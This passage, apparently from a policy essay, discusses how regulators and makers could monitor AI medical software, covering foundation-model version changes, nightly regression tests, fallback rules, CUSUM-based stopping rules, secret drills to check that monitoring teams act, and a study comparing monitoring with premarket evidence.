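Many products send the user's words to a foundation model on another company's servers. If that company changes the model, the chest pain chatbot might give different advice even though its maker changed nothing. The law firm Katten therefore expects, in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, that monitoring may have to cover the foundation model as well as the maker's own model. The FDA has asked which contracts and technical controls would help.

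Innolitics advises makers to negotiate for a fixed version of the model and for notice of changes. This works until the developer retires that version, so the contract should allow enough time to test its replacement. A maker can also record which version produced each answer and rerun a set of test questions every night to catch unannounced changes. Even a 1% chance of a false alarm each night would produce three or four a year, so the maker should repeat a failed test before acting. If the failure persists, the product should return to the earlier version or, if that is no longer available, stop giving advice.

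A maker that runs its own copy of a downloadable model avoids unannounced changes to it. The maker then has to decide when to adopt a better model, and retest the product when it does.

Restricting what the model does also limits the damage it can cause. According to Innolitics, UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025, uses a language model for conversation but follows a fixed medical protocol. A change to the model could make it misrecord a patient's answer but could not alter the protocol.

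### Stopping rules and how to test them

A regulator that accepts less evidence before release needs to be confident that a bad product will come off the market. The maker profits from further sales and usually holds much of the data, so the regulator should set in advance the rules for stopping the product's use. For the tool in the earlier example, independent reviewers could confirm cases at ten hospitals and update the CUSUM score every week. If the score crossed the alarm level and the maker didn't fix the problem within 14 days, the software would stop showing alerts. The authorisation could also expire after 18 months unless the maker had submitted the promised results, so that it couldn't keep selling the product by failing to collect the data.

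The regulator should also test whether people follow the rules. It could secretly give the monitoring team results from a deliberately weakened copy of the product, kept away from patients, and measure how long the team takes to order a shutdown. It could also publish every real alarm and the maker's response. If the team passed these drills but real alarms repeatedly led to an explanation from the maker and no change to the product, the rule would not be protecting anyone.

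Regulators could study whether monitoring can replace premarket evidence by collecting both for the same products. Makers of perhaps 30 products would complete the usual studies while a few hospitals used the products under close monitoring. One panel would see only the studies and another only the monitoring data, and each would decide which products should stay in use. If monitoring identified nearly all the products that the first panel rejected, and did so before many patients were harmed, it could reasonably replace the studies for similar products. If it missed many of them, regulators should keep requiring the studies.

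The comparison would reveal little unless some of the 30 products were bad. The products should also come from the low-risk part of the FDA's grid, because one that starts stroke treatment on its own could kill several patients before any monitoring system had enough cases to detect the problem.
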